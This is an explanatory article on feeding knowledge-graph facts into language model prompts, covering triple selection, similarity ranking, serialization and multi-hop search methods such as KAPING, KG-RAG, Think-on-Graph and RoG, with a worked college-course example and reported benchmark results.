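# Knowledge graphs as context in language model prompts: selecting facts, writing them as text, and the effect on relevance

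## What is a knowledge graph, and why put its facts in a prompt?

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between named things, such as a book and its author, a drug and the disease it treats, or a course and the topics it covers. Search engines, online shops and banks have used such graphs for years. Developers now also copy facts from a graph into a large language model's prompt, so that the model can answer from those facts as well as from its training. The usual name for this is graph-based retrieval-augmented generation. *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bonifati, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists PostgreSQL, Neo4j and Databricks among the database systems that have recently begun to support it.

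In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for the things of interest and edges for the relations between them. They intend this definition to be inclusive and note that the term's meaning is contentious. They trace the phrase back to at least 1972, and its modern use to Google's announcement of a product of that name in 2012.

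### Six facts about two courses

Suppose a small college keeps this graph:

- (Machine Learning, requires, Statistics I)
- (Machine Learning, has teacher, Ana Lind)
- (Machine Learning, covers, linear regression)
- (Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro)
- (Statistics I, covers, probability)
- (linear regression, builds on, probability)

Each line is a triple, a fact made of a subject, a relation and an object, written $(s, r, o)$. The subjects and objects are called entities, and the graph is the set of all its triples. This graph has six entities (two courses, two topics and two people) and four relations. Each link between entities is one hop, so Ben Okoro is two hops from Machine Learning, through Statistics I.

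An ontology is the graph's list of allowed types and relations, together with rules about how they combine. The college's ontology might list three types (course, topic, person) and specify that "has teacher" runs from a course to a person. Rules can also yield new facts. If the ontology declares "requires" to be transitive and somebody adds (Statistics I, requires, Algebra), a program can derive that Machine Learning requires Algebra, though nobody typed that in. Much of this is convention. Hogan and colleagues imagine one ontology in which an event has exactly one venue, so that the Olympics do not count as an event, and another in which an event may have several. (Usage wobbles too. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) treats "schema" and "ontology" as two names for one thing, while *Data Overdose?* (2025) keeps "schema" for the blueprint of how the data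 should be laid out.)

The six triples include no second teacher for Statistics I. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the graph is false, so the course has no second teacher. Under the open-world assumption, it may have one whom nobody has entered yet. OWL, the most widely adopted ontology language, uses the open-world assumption. The choice of assumption determines whether an answer that goes beyond the graph is false or only unproven.

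### Who builds the graphs

Wikidata is the best-known general graph. About 24,000 volunteers maintain it each month, and it holds roughly 119 million entries, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). Two others, DBpedia and YAGO, draw on Wikipedia. Companies also keep private graphs.

Other graphs cover one field in more depth. *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions CMeKG, a medical graph of diseases, symptoms, treatments and drugs. The invented college above is modeled on an educational graph from the University of Siegen, described in *Knowledge Graphs as Context Sources for LLM-Based Explanations of Learning Recommendations* (Rasheed, Weber and Fathi, 2024). The graph arranges teaching materials in four levels: learning goals, courses, topics and open educational resources. Experts curated the content, and a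 text-mining program then added links between items whose topics were similar enough, so even an expert-built graph can contain relations that no expert wrote.

A model can also build the whole graph by extracting entities and the relations between them from a collection of documents and storing the result as triples. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a pipeline that also groups the graph into communities and summarizes each in advance, so that a model can answer broad questions about the whole collection. One risk is that the model misreads a sentence and stores a false triple that looks exactly like a correct one.

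### What a model has without the graph

A prompt is all the text a language model receives before it starts to answer, including the question and any instructions or material that come with it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce an answer one token at a time. The context window is the limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once. Longer prompts also take more computation.

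With only a question in the prompt, the model has to rely on parametric knowledge, meaning what it can say from its training. The name refers to the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Given a text that broke off after the words "The Sun" and no document to consult, an early language model called BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its parameters.

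*Wikidata Search Traces* (Langlais, 2026) describes the knowledge a model gains from training as least reliable for less prominent entities. That knowledge also stops at the date the training data ends. A model that lacks a fact may still produce a fluent answer. This is commonly called hallucination, though papers define the term differently. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) uses it for factually wrong answers, while Peng and colleagues also include fabricated information.

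### From question to answer

A retrieval-augmented generation system searches for relevant material before it writes an answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for a system with two jointly trained parts. A retriever searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages for those closest to the question, and a generator (BART, with 400 million parameters) wrote an answer from the question and the retrieved passages joined together. Many later systems skip the joint training and paste the retrieved material into an existing model's prompt. The graph version retrieves triples, or larger pieces of a graph, instead of passages.

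Peng and colleagues write the graph version as a probability. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer, $\mathcal{G}$ the whole graph and $G$ any part of it:

$$p(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) = \sum_{G \subseteq \mathcal{G}} p_\phi(a \mid q, G)\, p_\theta(G \mid q, \mathcal{G}) \approx p_\phi(a \mid q, G^*)\, p_\theta(G^* \mid q, \mathcal{G})$$

The sum runs over every possible selection of facts, weighting each by how likely the retriever is to choose it. Systems don't compute this sum in practice because six triples already allow 64 selections, and each new triple doubles the number. Instead, the system picks one selection, $G^*$, and generates from it alone. If $G^*$ lacks a needed fact, the generator can rely only on its parametric knowledge.

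Now take the question "Who teaches the course that students need before Machine Learning?"

The system first matches a name in the question to the right item in the graph, a step called entity linking. The college's graph has one item called Machine Learning, but a bigger graph might have a course, a research field and a journal with that name. If the system picks the wrong one, every later step uses the wrong item.

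The system then selects a subgraph, the part of the graph meant for this prompt, because large graphs do not fit in a context window, as *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) notes. Taking every triple that includes Machine Learning gives three facts but misses the answer, which is two hops away. Going two hops brings in all six. Only two of those form the answer path, the triples that lead from the question's entity to the answer: Machine Learning requires Statistics I, and Statistics I has teacher Ben Okoro. The other four are distractor triples. Systems therefore usually rank the candidates, often by similarity to the question, and keep the top few. In this example, the system keeps four.

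The next step is serialization, which means writing the subgraph out as text in a fixed format. Baek and colleagues leave each triple as it is, so the model receives "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)", including the brackets. In *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example of rewriting a triple as a full sentence. The triple records that Marcel Grossmann introduced Riemannian geometry to Albert Einstein, but the sentence also mentions that Einstein applied the geometry in developing general relativity, which is not in the triple. Rewriting facts as fluent prose can bring in other facts, from the graph or from elsewhere.

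The last addition before the model runs is a grounding instruction, the sentence that tells it how far to rely on the supplied facts. Baek and colleagues use a mild one, which introduces the triples as facts "meaningful to answer the question" and does not forbid anything else. A stricter version for the college would give this prompt:

```
Answer from the facts below and from nothing else.

(Machine Learning, requires, Statistics I)
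(Machine Learning, has teacher, Ana Lind)
(Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro)
(Statistics I, covers, probability)

Question: Who teaches the course that students need
before Machine Learning?
```

The model then generates its answer, ideally "Ben Okoro".

Some systems repeat or reorder these steps. Langlais studies agents, which are models that explore Wikidata on their own through repeated searches. The search results stay in a separate working memory, and the model examines selected pieces of them. This avoids adding every large result directly to the model's context, which is one of the obstacles Langlais set out to remove.

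### The reasons people give

The people who build these systems offer several reasons for them, none of which is evidence by itself that answers improve.

One reason to put a graph's facts in a prompt is to give the model facts that it did not get from training. Bonifati and colleagues name specialist, up-to-date and proprietary knowledge. The college's facts are proprietary, so a model could not learn from public text who teaches Statistics I there. When the teacher changes, somebody can edit one triple instead of retraining the model, but the graph will be out of date until they do. Baek and colleagues ran one of their tests on Freebase, an older general graph, and then added a version on Wikidata because Freebase was out of date.

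Another advantage of triples is brevity. A triple states a fact in a few words, while a passage may take a paragraph. Peng and colleagues expect the shorter input to reduce the known tendency of models to overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Baek and colleagues add that the model only has to pick out the triple containing the answer instead of searching through long documents. Both arguments assume that only a few triples are selected, since a thousand would also make the prompt long.

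Advocates also point to traceability. Wikimedia Deutschland argues that developers can cite Wikidata as the source of an answer and users can follow the citation back. This is a real convenience, but it is easy to read too much into it. If the prompt contains the triple about *Lady Susan* and the model answers "Jane Austen", the answer agrees with the triple, yet the model might have given the same name without it. Agreement with a source doesn't establish that the source produced the answer. (With the college's private facts that ambiguity mostly goes away, since the model had no other way to learn them.)

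However, keeping and searching an external store adds expense. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) cites storage and running costs as its reason for instead training retrieved knowledge into an added memory, so that the model can do without the search.

### Wrong, unsupported, or beside the point

An answer can go wrong in three ways that people often run together. Suppose that Ben Okoro does teach Statistics I, that Carla Ruiz joined him this term, and that nobody has yet entered her in the graph. Ana Lind has never taught the course. Here are three possible replies to the question in the prompt above:

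| Reply | True at the college? | Backed by the supplied facts? | To the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Lind." | No | No | Yes |
| "Ben Okoro and Carla Ruiz." | Yes | Only Okoro | Yes |
| "Statistics I covers probability." | Yes | Yes | No |

"Ana Lind" is a wrong answer. Her name appears in the prompt as the teacher of Machine Learning, and a distractor triple like this can lead the model to a wrong answer. "Ben Okoro and Carla Ruiz" is true but unsupported, because nothing in the prompt backs the second name. The remark about probability is true and a triple fully supports it, but it is irrelevant because the question was about a teacher.

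To find each fault, we compare the answer with something different: the world, the supplied facts, or the question. The second comparison measures faithfulness, the degree to which an answer matches the supplied facts. An answer can be faithful but false, or unfaithful but true. If Okoro had retired over the summer and nobody had updated the graph, "Ben Okoro" would be faithful but wrong. The reverse occurred in the original experiments of Lewis and colleagues. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their 2020 system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents and some from the model's parameters.

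Fact-checking labels can separate the first two faults. In FEVER, one of the tests that Lewis and colleagues used, systems decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. On the open-world reading, the claim about Ruiz would be labelled "not enough information". It would be labelled "refuted" only if the ontology limited each course to one teacher. But the remark about probability would be labelled "supported", since each claim is judged without reference to a question.

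The third fault usually appears as an extra sentence after a good answer, as in "Ben Okoro. Statistics I covers probability." Rasheed and colleagues found it in GPT-4's explanations of recommended courses and described it as text that was "correct in general but not related to the user intent". Other papers use looser terms. Baek and colleagues, for example, warn that unrelated triples can mislead a model into "incorrect answers", then say that filtering out those triples prevents "irrelevant answers", apparently meaning the same thing.

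## How are facts about the things a question names found and ranked?

The simplest way to choose facts for a prompt is to start from the things the question names and consider only the triples attached to them. In 2023 Baek and colleagues built a system called KAPING (Knowledge-Augmented language model PromptING) that works this way. It is still a good system to learn from because it has few parts, none of them needs extra training, and the team tested several of them separately. However, the models they ran it with, including T5, OPT and GPT-3, are long out of date.

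Baek and colleagues filtered the triples because most of what a graph holds about an entity is irrelevant to any one question. For a question about Poseidon, Wikidata had 60 triples, mostly about things like genre and publication date. In WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a set of general-knowledge questions with answers in Freebase, 27% of the questions had more than 1,000 candidate triples. They capped the input at 1,024 tokens for T5 and similar models, so 1,000 triples would not have fitted even at two tokens each.

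### Finding the right item

KAPING starts with entity linking, then collects every triple that has the linked entity as its subject or object. These one-hop triples are the only candidates, so ranking cannot recover the right fact after a linking error.

Baek and colleagues measured this loss on Mintaka, a set of harder questions that includes comparisons ("which of these two is older?") and superlatives. Crowd workers wrote the questions and paired them with Wikidata items. The study's main tests used the dataset's own entity labels, which is close to assuming perfect linking. With those labels, 40% of the questions had an answer among the one-hop triples. With an automatic linker, ReFinED, the figure fell to 22%.

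Answer accuracy also fell when the automatic linker replaced the supplied labels, though by different amounts across models. Without any triples, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model answered 26.8% of the Mintaka questions correctly. KAPING raised that to 33.4% with the supplied labels, but only to 28.4% with the automatic linker, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. The larger T0 model lost about two fifths of its gain. Baek and colleagues call the drop slight, and in percentage points it is, but anyone deciding whether to build such a system should look at the gain that remains with the automatic linker, since real users don't label the entities in their questions.

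One remedy is to keep several possible matches. In *BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the entities in a question and drafts some possible answers. A program then looks up each name in the graph and by default keeps the three items with the closest spelling. It can also compare embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) when spelling is a poor guide. The matching has to link "Jamaican people" to the item "Jamaica", for example. Keeping three items makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also brings in the triples around the wrong ones, which the ranking then has to remove.

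### Scoring the candidates

KAPING next turns each candidate triple into a string of text and gives it to an embedding model. Such a model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. KAPING uses MPNet, an off-the-shelf model trained on a billion pairs of sentences, for both the question and the triples. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a triple vector $\mathbf{t}$,

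$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the triples by this score and keeps the top $K$.

Suppose the college's graph now also includes the room and exam date for Statistics I, and a student asks, "Who teaches Statistics I?" Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the made-up vectors below have two so that the arithmetic is easy to check. Let the question's vector be $(3, 4)$, which has length 5.

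| Candidate triple | Vector | Cosine with the question | Kept at K = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Statistics I, has teacher, Ben Okoro) | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.97 | Yes |
| (Statistics I, taught in, Room 4) | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | Yes |
| (Statistics I, covers, probability) | (12, 5) | 56/65 = 0.86 | No |
| (Machine Learning, requires, Statistics I) | (1, 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 | No |
| (Statistics I, has exam on, 12 June) | (12, −5) | 16/65 = 0.25 | No |

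The prompt includes a necessary fact about the teacher and an unnecessary one about the room. The room fact scores well because "taught in" resembles "teaches". All five candidates contain "Statistics I", so the course's name has little effect on their ranking, which depends mostly on the relation and the other entity.

Context recall is the share of the needed facts that the prompt supplies, here one out of one. Context precision is the share of the supplied facts that are relevant, here one out of two. KAPING keeps ten triples, so if a question needs only one, precision is at most 10%, compared with 0.1% for a prompt containing a thousand candidates. The other nine triples are distractors.

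### How often the right triple made the list

To test the ranking, Baek and colleagues checked whether at least one of the top ten triples contained a correct answer. They compared MPNet with two crude alternatives. One picked candidate triples at random, and the other picked those with the most common relations in the graph. They ran each method first on one-hop candidates and then on candidates up to two hops away.

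| Questions and graph | Hops | Random | Most common relations | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, Freebase | 1 | 25.1% | 15.9% | 60.6% |
| WebQSP, Freebase | 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 58.5% |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 1 | 22.6% | 15.9% | 64.4% |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 2 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 62.6% |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 1 | 11.5% | 12.5% | 25.4% |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 2 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 26.7% |

MPNet ranked triples much better in every test than random choice or a preference for common relations. Preferring common relations worked poorly, and on WebQSP's one-hop candidates it did worse than random choice, perhaps because a relation that nearly every entity has is seldom the one a question is about. The choice of embedding model mattered much less, as TAS-B, which encodes questions and triples separately, scored within about one point of MPNet on all three one-hop tests.

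In the Mintaka rows, 40% of the questions had an answer within one hop, and MPNet ranked an answer in the top ten for 25%. If both percentages refer to the same questions, the one-hop limit excluded the answers to 60% of them, and the ranking left out the answers to another 15%. Widening the pool to two hops brought an answer within reach for 62% of the questions, but the share with an answer in the top ten rose by barely one point. Most of the newly reachable answers ranked too low among the much larger set of candidates. Baek and colleagues kept KAPING to one hop for this reason, and later systems search for distant facts along paths instead.

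(The test is also a little generous. A triple can contain the right name without being the right fact. If Ben Okoro had also written the textbook for Statistics I, a triple about the textbook would count as a success for the question about who teaches it.)

Better selection led to better answers. Averaged over eleven models, accuracy on WebQSP with Freebase was 29.6% without triples, 37.2% with ten random ones and 47.9% with KAPING's ten. On Mintaka, the corresponding figures were 26.2%, 28.2% and 32.3%. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gained ten points on WebQSP but only half a point on Mintaka. When the ten triples did not include an answer, models did worse than with no triples.

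Baek and colleagues also tried answering with the entity in the top-ranked triple, without a language model. This did worse than asking a language model with no triples in its prompt, except on WebQSP with Freebase.

Ten triples is a small number by later standards. *SkewRoute* (2025) tests SubgraphRAG, a newer system, with 100 retrieved triples in each prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, SubgraphRAG's first answer was right for 84.2% of questions in WebQSP and 57.9% in ComplexWebQuestions, where an answer can be up to four hops away. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 78.6% and 49.9%. The models and the scoring differ too much from KAPING's for a fair comparison of 10 triples with 100. But using 100 triples clearly favors recall over precision, and it leaves most of the work of picking out the relevant ones to the model.

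### Pruning a medical graph

With a fixed $K$ of ten, the prompt gets ten triples whether the question needs one or asks for thirty genes. *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a cutoff that adapts to the candidates. Their system, KG-RAG, answers questions about diseases from SPOKE, a graph that combines 41 biomedical databases and has 42 million nodes and 160 million edges.

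KG-RAG first uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract the disease names from the question. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 had better precision and recall than models trained specifically for this job. A small embedding model, MiniLM, then matches each name to a disease in SPOKE, and it found the right one 99.7% of the time. If GPT-3.5 finds no disease, the system embeds the entire question and takes the five closest diseases.

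The contrast with Mintaka's linking losses is large, but the tasks are very different, since KG-RAG only has to recognize diseases, while a general linker must handle films, rivers and football clubs. Soman and colleagues have also tried a wider version as a proof of concept, covering more than 87,000 nodes, including genes, proteins and symptoms.

The system then fetches the disease's neighbors and applies filters that don't depend on the question. It keeps only treatments that have reached at least phase 3 of clinical trials and only proteins from Swiss-Prot, a curated database. It leaves out links between genes and diseases that come from text mining. These rules filter for the quality of the evidence, which a similarity score doesn't measure, because a poorly supported claim about hypertension can be as close in wording to a question about hypertension as a well-supported one.

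After the filters, KG-RAG turns the remaining triples into simple English ("disease hypertension associates Gene VHL") and compares each one with the question. A triple has to pass two tests:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{t}) > P_{75} \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{t}) \geq 0.5$$

Here $P_{75}$ is the 75th percentile of the scores for that disease, so only about the top quarter can pass. If a disease has 400 associations, roughly 100 pass the first test. The second test sets a minimum score, because even the top quarter may be poor matches. If no association is close enough, the system can send none.

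Keeping a quarter of a very long list still leaves many associations, so Soman and colleagues also capped the number. They tried different limits, saw performance level off, and settled on 150 for most tasks and 100 for true-or-false questions.

The percentile rule can discard relevant facts. If someone asks for every gene associated with a disease, and genes make up half of the disease's associations, the rule drops at least half of those genes because it keeps at most a quarter of all the associations.

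Soman and colleagues compared retrieval methods on 100 questions they wrote from links between diseases and genes in SPOKE. One competing method, Cypher-RAG, gives a language model a description of the graph's structure and has it write a database query. The other uses an ordinary word index to find the disease.

| Method | Retrieval accuracy | Accuracy with names in lowercase | Average tokens used |
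|---|---|---|---|
| KG-RAG | 97% | 97% | 3,693 |
| Cypher-RAG | 75% | 0% | 8,006 |
| Word index | 61% | 58% | 10,590 |

KG-RAG used 54% fewer tokens than Cypher-RAG and 65% fewer than the word index. Soman and colleagues attribute Cypher-RAG's high count to the description of the graph in its prompt, which KG-RAG doesn't need, so not all of the reduction comes from pruning. Cypher-RAG collapses on lowercase names because it relies on exact matches, a fault that some preprocessing might fix. The questions also suit KG-RAG, since each one is about a disease and its answer is known to be in the graph.

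KG-RAG was also tested as a whole system on two other question sets, which domain experts had reviewed. Accuracy on true-or-false questions rose from between 0.87 and 0.90 to about 0.95 for all three models. On multiple-choice questions with five options, where baseline accuracy was lower, it rose from 0.31 to 0.53 for Llama-2-13b, from 0.63 to 0.79 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 0.68 to 0.74 for GPT-4. These gains are large, but the baseline had no graph facts, so the scores do not separate the benefit of pruning from the benefit of having the facts.

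GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5, and Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may be the better "context listener". Their statistical test treats 1,000 random resamples of the same 306 questions as 1,000 separate observations, which makes the difference look far more certain than it is.

### Where similarity goes wrong

A fact can be similar to a question without being useful in answering it. In one example from Baek and colleagues, the question is where the musician Alex Chilton died. The four top-ranked triples give the place, manner, cause and date of his death. All four closely resemble the question, but only the first answers it. Given these triples, GPT-3 named New Orleans and then added the date and the heart attack. KAPING's accuracy measure counts any reply that contains the right name as correct, so the additions did not lower the score.

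The opposite error happens when the needed fact doesn't look like the question. Suppose a student asks, "Whom should I email if I miss the Statistics I exam?" The useful triple is the one about Ben Okoro, but the question doesn't mention teaching, and the triple about the exam date looks much closer to it. The useful triple can still rank high if the embedding model has learned that students write to their teachers about missed exams, which a good model may have.

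Specialist vocabulary makes such associations harder to learn from general text. Soman and colleagues compared MiniLM, a general embedding model, with PubMedBert, which had been trained on biomedical writing. They scored the final answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. On questions about one disease, the system averaged 0.67 with PubMedBert and 0.61 with MiniLM. Relation names can also be obscure. Few questions resemble "ASSOCIATES_DaG", SPOKE's label for a link between a disease and a gene. This is one reason to put triples into plain English before ranking them.

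Ranking also scores each triple separately, although some questions need several triples together. Finding which of two courses has more students requires both enrollment figures, but the top-ranked triples could all be about one course. On questions that named two diseases, KG-RAG's score with PubMedBert fell from 0.67 to 0.40. GPT-4 wrote the answers in this test, so some of the drop may be due to GPT-4 rather than the ranking.

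### Letting a language model choose

Having a language model choose among the candidates avoids some of these problems. In the simplest version, the system puts the question and the candidate triples into a prompt and asks the model to copy out the ones that would help. A model that reads the question about the missed exam can work out that the teacher is the person to email. The model might invent a triple, but a program can catch that by checking each line of the reply against the original list.

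Having the model read a thousand candidates would require the long prompt that filtering was meant to avoid. Mavromatis and colleagues include a method that selects facts in stages. The program gathers the one-hop triples around the linked entities, the model selects the relevant relations, and the program drops every triple with another relation. The model then picks the entities to explore next from the remaining triples, and the cycle repeats, up to three times by default. The model can stop early by selecting no entities.

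With two model calls per round, that makes as many as six calls before the model starts on the answer, and they have to run one after another because each depends on the last. For a related system, *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an average of 25 milliseconds for retrieval and 2,300 milliseconds for generating an answer. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) measured a document-search system in which a model rewrites each query before the search. Rewriting the query and writing the answer each took 45 to 50% of the total time, while retrieval took at most 5%. A reply that only lists a few relations should take less time than a full answer because it is shorter, but six of them would still add far more delay than a similarity search.

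Mavromatis and colleagues therefore offer similarity scoring as the more efficient alternative. They also point out two weaknesses of step-by-step selection that a better model might not fix. It depends on where the search starts, so a linking error can send it to the wrong part of the graph. It is also poorly suited to questions that require a calculation over many triples, such as a count or an average, which a database query handles directly.

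Their full system combines the model's choices with path searches and database queries, and it beat the next-best retrieval method by 4.5 percentage points. Because the result is for the combination, it doesn't establish how much a model's choice of triples adds over a plain similarity ranking.

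## How are facts several links away from the question found?

Collecting every triple around an entity is practical for one hop but soon becomes impossible with more. If each entity has about 50 links, one hop gives 50 triples, two hops give about 2,500 and three hops give 125,000. At ten tokens per triple, the three-hop collection would take 1.25 million tokens, and nearly all of its triples would be distractors. Collections from real graphs grow at a similar rate. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) was tested on WebQSP with Freebase facts from within two hops of each question's entities, an average of 4,252 links per question.

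Ranking this larger pool by similarity to the question works badly. Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, took the 100 triples most similar to each WebQSP question. On average these contained 94% of the answers to one-hop questions but only 25% of the answers to two-hop questions. For example, the earlier question about who teaches the course needed before Machine Learning doesn't mention Statistics I, so it shares little wording with the triple that answers it.

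### Writing a query

One solution is to have the language model translate the question into a formal query and let the database do the searching. In SPARQL, the query language that Wikidata uses, the college question becomes:

```
SELECT ?teacher WHERE {
  :MachineLearning :requires ?course .
  ?course :hasTeacher ?teacher .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The database finds every pair of values that makes both lines true and returns the teacher, Ben Okoro. A variant of the query that starts with CONSTRUCT returns the matching triples instead, so the prompt can include the whole answer path. Cypher, the language of the Neo4j database, works on the same principle.

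A correct query returns exactly the needed facts, however many links each entity has. It can also count results and exclude some of them. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives the example of a query for the mushers who took part in the 1997 Yukon Quest but didn't win it.

However, a small mistake can make a query fail. A syntax error stops it from running, and if the model writes "taughtBy" where the graph has "hasTeacher", the query runs but returns nothing. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes both failures as common. A correct query also returns nothing if the graph lacks one of the facts. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about Australia, for which the model identified the right relations but the graph had no "majority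 party" link. The worst case is a query that runs but answers a different question. Without its first line, the query above would return every teacher in the college, with no error message.

Luo and colleagues collected older published scores in which a 2020 query generator called QGG answered 73.0% of WebQSP questions correctly and a 2022 system that retrieved paths answered 68.9%. On the harder ComplexWebQuestions, the path system did better, with 50.2% against 36.9% for QGG. Current models write much better code, so these scores are weak evidence of what those models could do.

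More recently, Cattaneo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write questions and matching SPARQL queries. The model had the relevant triples and their identifiers in its prompt, yet only 10 to 25% of its attempts were included in the final dataset. Because an attempt could also fail for reasons other than a faulty query, such as an outdated fact, this figure gives only a rough idea of how hard the queries are to write.

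### Letting the model lead the search

Think-on-Graph (ToG), the system that Sun and colleagues built, has the language model explore the graph one hop at a time. It resembles the staged selection by Mavromatis and colleagues, but it keeps track of whole paths. It uses beam search, which means keeping a fixed number of promising paths at each step and dropping the rest. With $N$ for that number and $D$ for the maximum depth, the procedure is:

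1. The model picks out the entities in the question.
2. A program lists the relations attached to the current entities. The model scores them and keeps the best $N$.
3. The program follows those relations, and the model keeps the best $N$ of the entities they lead to.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers. Otherwise the search returns to step 2, for up to $D$ rounds.

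Suppose $N$ is 2 and the question is again "Who teaches the course that students need before Machine Learning?" The search starts at Machine Learning, which has three relations. The model might score "requires" at 0.6, "has teacher" at 0.4 and "covers" at 0. The search keeps the two highest-scoring relations, which lead to Statistics I and Ana Lind. The model then judges that these facts identify the right course but not its teacher. In the second round, "has teacher" leads from Statistics I to Ben Okoro, so the search stops and the model answers.

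That took six calls to the model after it had picked out Machine Learning: three to score relations, two to judge whether the facts were enough and one to answer. Each chosen relation led to only one entity, so step 3 needed no calls. The maximum is $2ND + D + 1$, or 22 calls with the paper's setting of 3 for both $N$ and $D$. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 14.3 calls on ComplexWebQuestions and 11.2 on WebQSP.

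If the model had kept only one relation and preferred "has teacher", the search would have gone to Ana Lind and missed the answer. When Sun and colleagues kept only the best path in a test with ChatGPT, accuracy on WebQSP fell from 76.2% to 46.1%, below the 62.0% that ChatGPT achieved without a graph.

The full system needs no training, and its gains were large for 2023. GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a graph answered 67.3% of WebQSP questions and 46.0% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly. With ToG, its WebQSP score rose to 82.6%. On ComplexWebQuestions, ToG and a variant that uses fewer model calls by picking entities at random in step 3 scored 67.6% and 69.5%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which. Having the model choose the entities therefore made little difference there, but having it choose the relations as well mattered more. When Sun and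 colleagues used a small embedding model for both choices instead, the maximum number of calls to the language model fell to four, but ChatGPT's accuracy on WebQSP dropped from 76.2% to 66.3%.

If ToG's search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information, the model answers from its parametric knowledge. Sun and colleagues attribute roughly 20% of the correct answers to that knowledge alone and about another 7% to a mixture of that knowledge and the graph. They also found that in about 21% of correct cases, the explored paths shared no relation with the reference path. They interpret this as ToG finding new routes, but some of those answers may have come from the model's parametric knowledge.

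### Planning the path first

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (RoG), the model writes a plan, which is the sequence of relations to follow, before a program searches the graph. For the college question, a good plan is "requires", then "has teacher". The program starts at Machine Learning and collects every chain of triples that fits the plan. If Statistics I had five teachers, the program would find all five, whereas a beam search that keeps two entities would drop three. The plan doesn't name Ben Okoro or any other teacher, so it still works after the college replaces him.

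The model has to know the graph's relation names to write usable plans. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions paired with the shortest paths from their entities to their answers. In their system, RoG, the fine-tuned model writes three plans per question, and a model then answers from all the paths that the program finds. RoG answered 85.7% of WebQSP questions and 62.6% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly. The plans also raised the scores of ChatGPT, which had no such training, from 66.8% to 81.5% on WebQSP and from 39.9% to 52.7% on ComplexWebQuestions.

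The first pair of scores is probably too high. Luo and colleagues trained RoG on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions together, and Li and colleagues found that over half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appeared in the ComplexWebQuestions training set. When Li and colleagues retrained RoG on each set separately, its WebQSP score fell from 86.7% to 82.2% by their measure, and its ComplexWebQuestions score fell by a little over one point.

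Luo and colleagues also replaced RoG's plans with random paths. They measured F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are returned. On WebQSP, F1 was 0.71 with real plans, 0.50 with no paths and 0.35 with random paths. They conclude that random paths are worse than none, but on ComplexWebQuestions random paths scored higher than no paths, 0.38 to 0.34. Real plans clearly helped on both datasets.

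### Scoring a whole neighborhood at once

SubgraphRAG, by Li and colleagues, uses a small neural network to score every triple near the question's entities instead of following paths. It then puts the top 100 or so triples into the prompt. For each triple, the network receives embeddings of the question and of the triple's subject, relation and object, along with numbers that describe the triple's position relative to the question's entities. Plain similarity ranking leaves out this positional information.

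To compute those numbers, the system gives each entity in the question a value of 1 and every other entity 0. It then repeatedly replaces each entity's value with the average value of the entities that point to it:

$$s_e^{(l+1)} = \operatorname{mean}\{\, s_{e'}^{(l)} : (e', r, e) \in \mathcal{G} \,\}$$

In the college graph, Machine Learning starts with 1. After one round, Statistics I has 1, because Machine Learning is the only entity pointing to it, and Ben Okoro still has 0. After two rounds, Ben Okoro has 1. An entity's sequence of values therefore encodes its distance from Machine Learning. The system also repeats the calculation with the links reversed and gives the network both sets of values.

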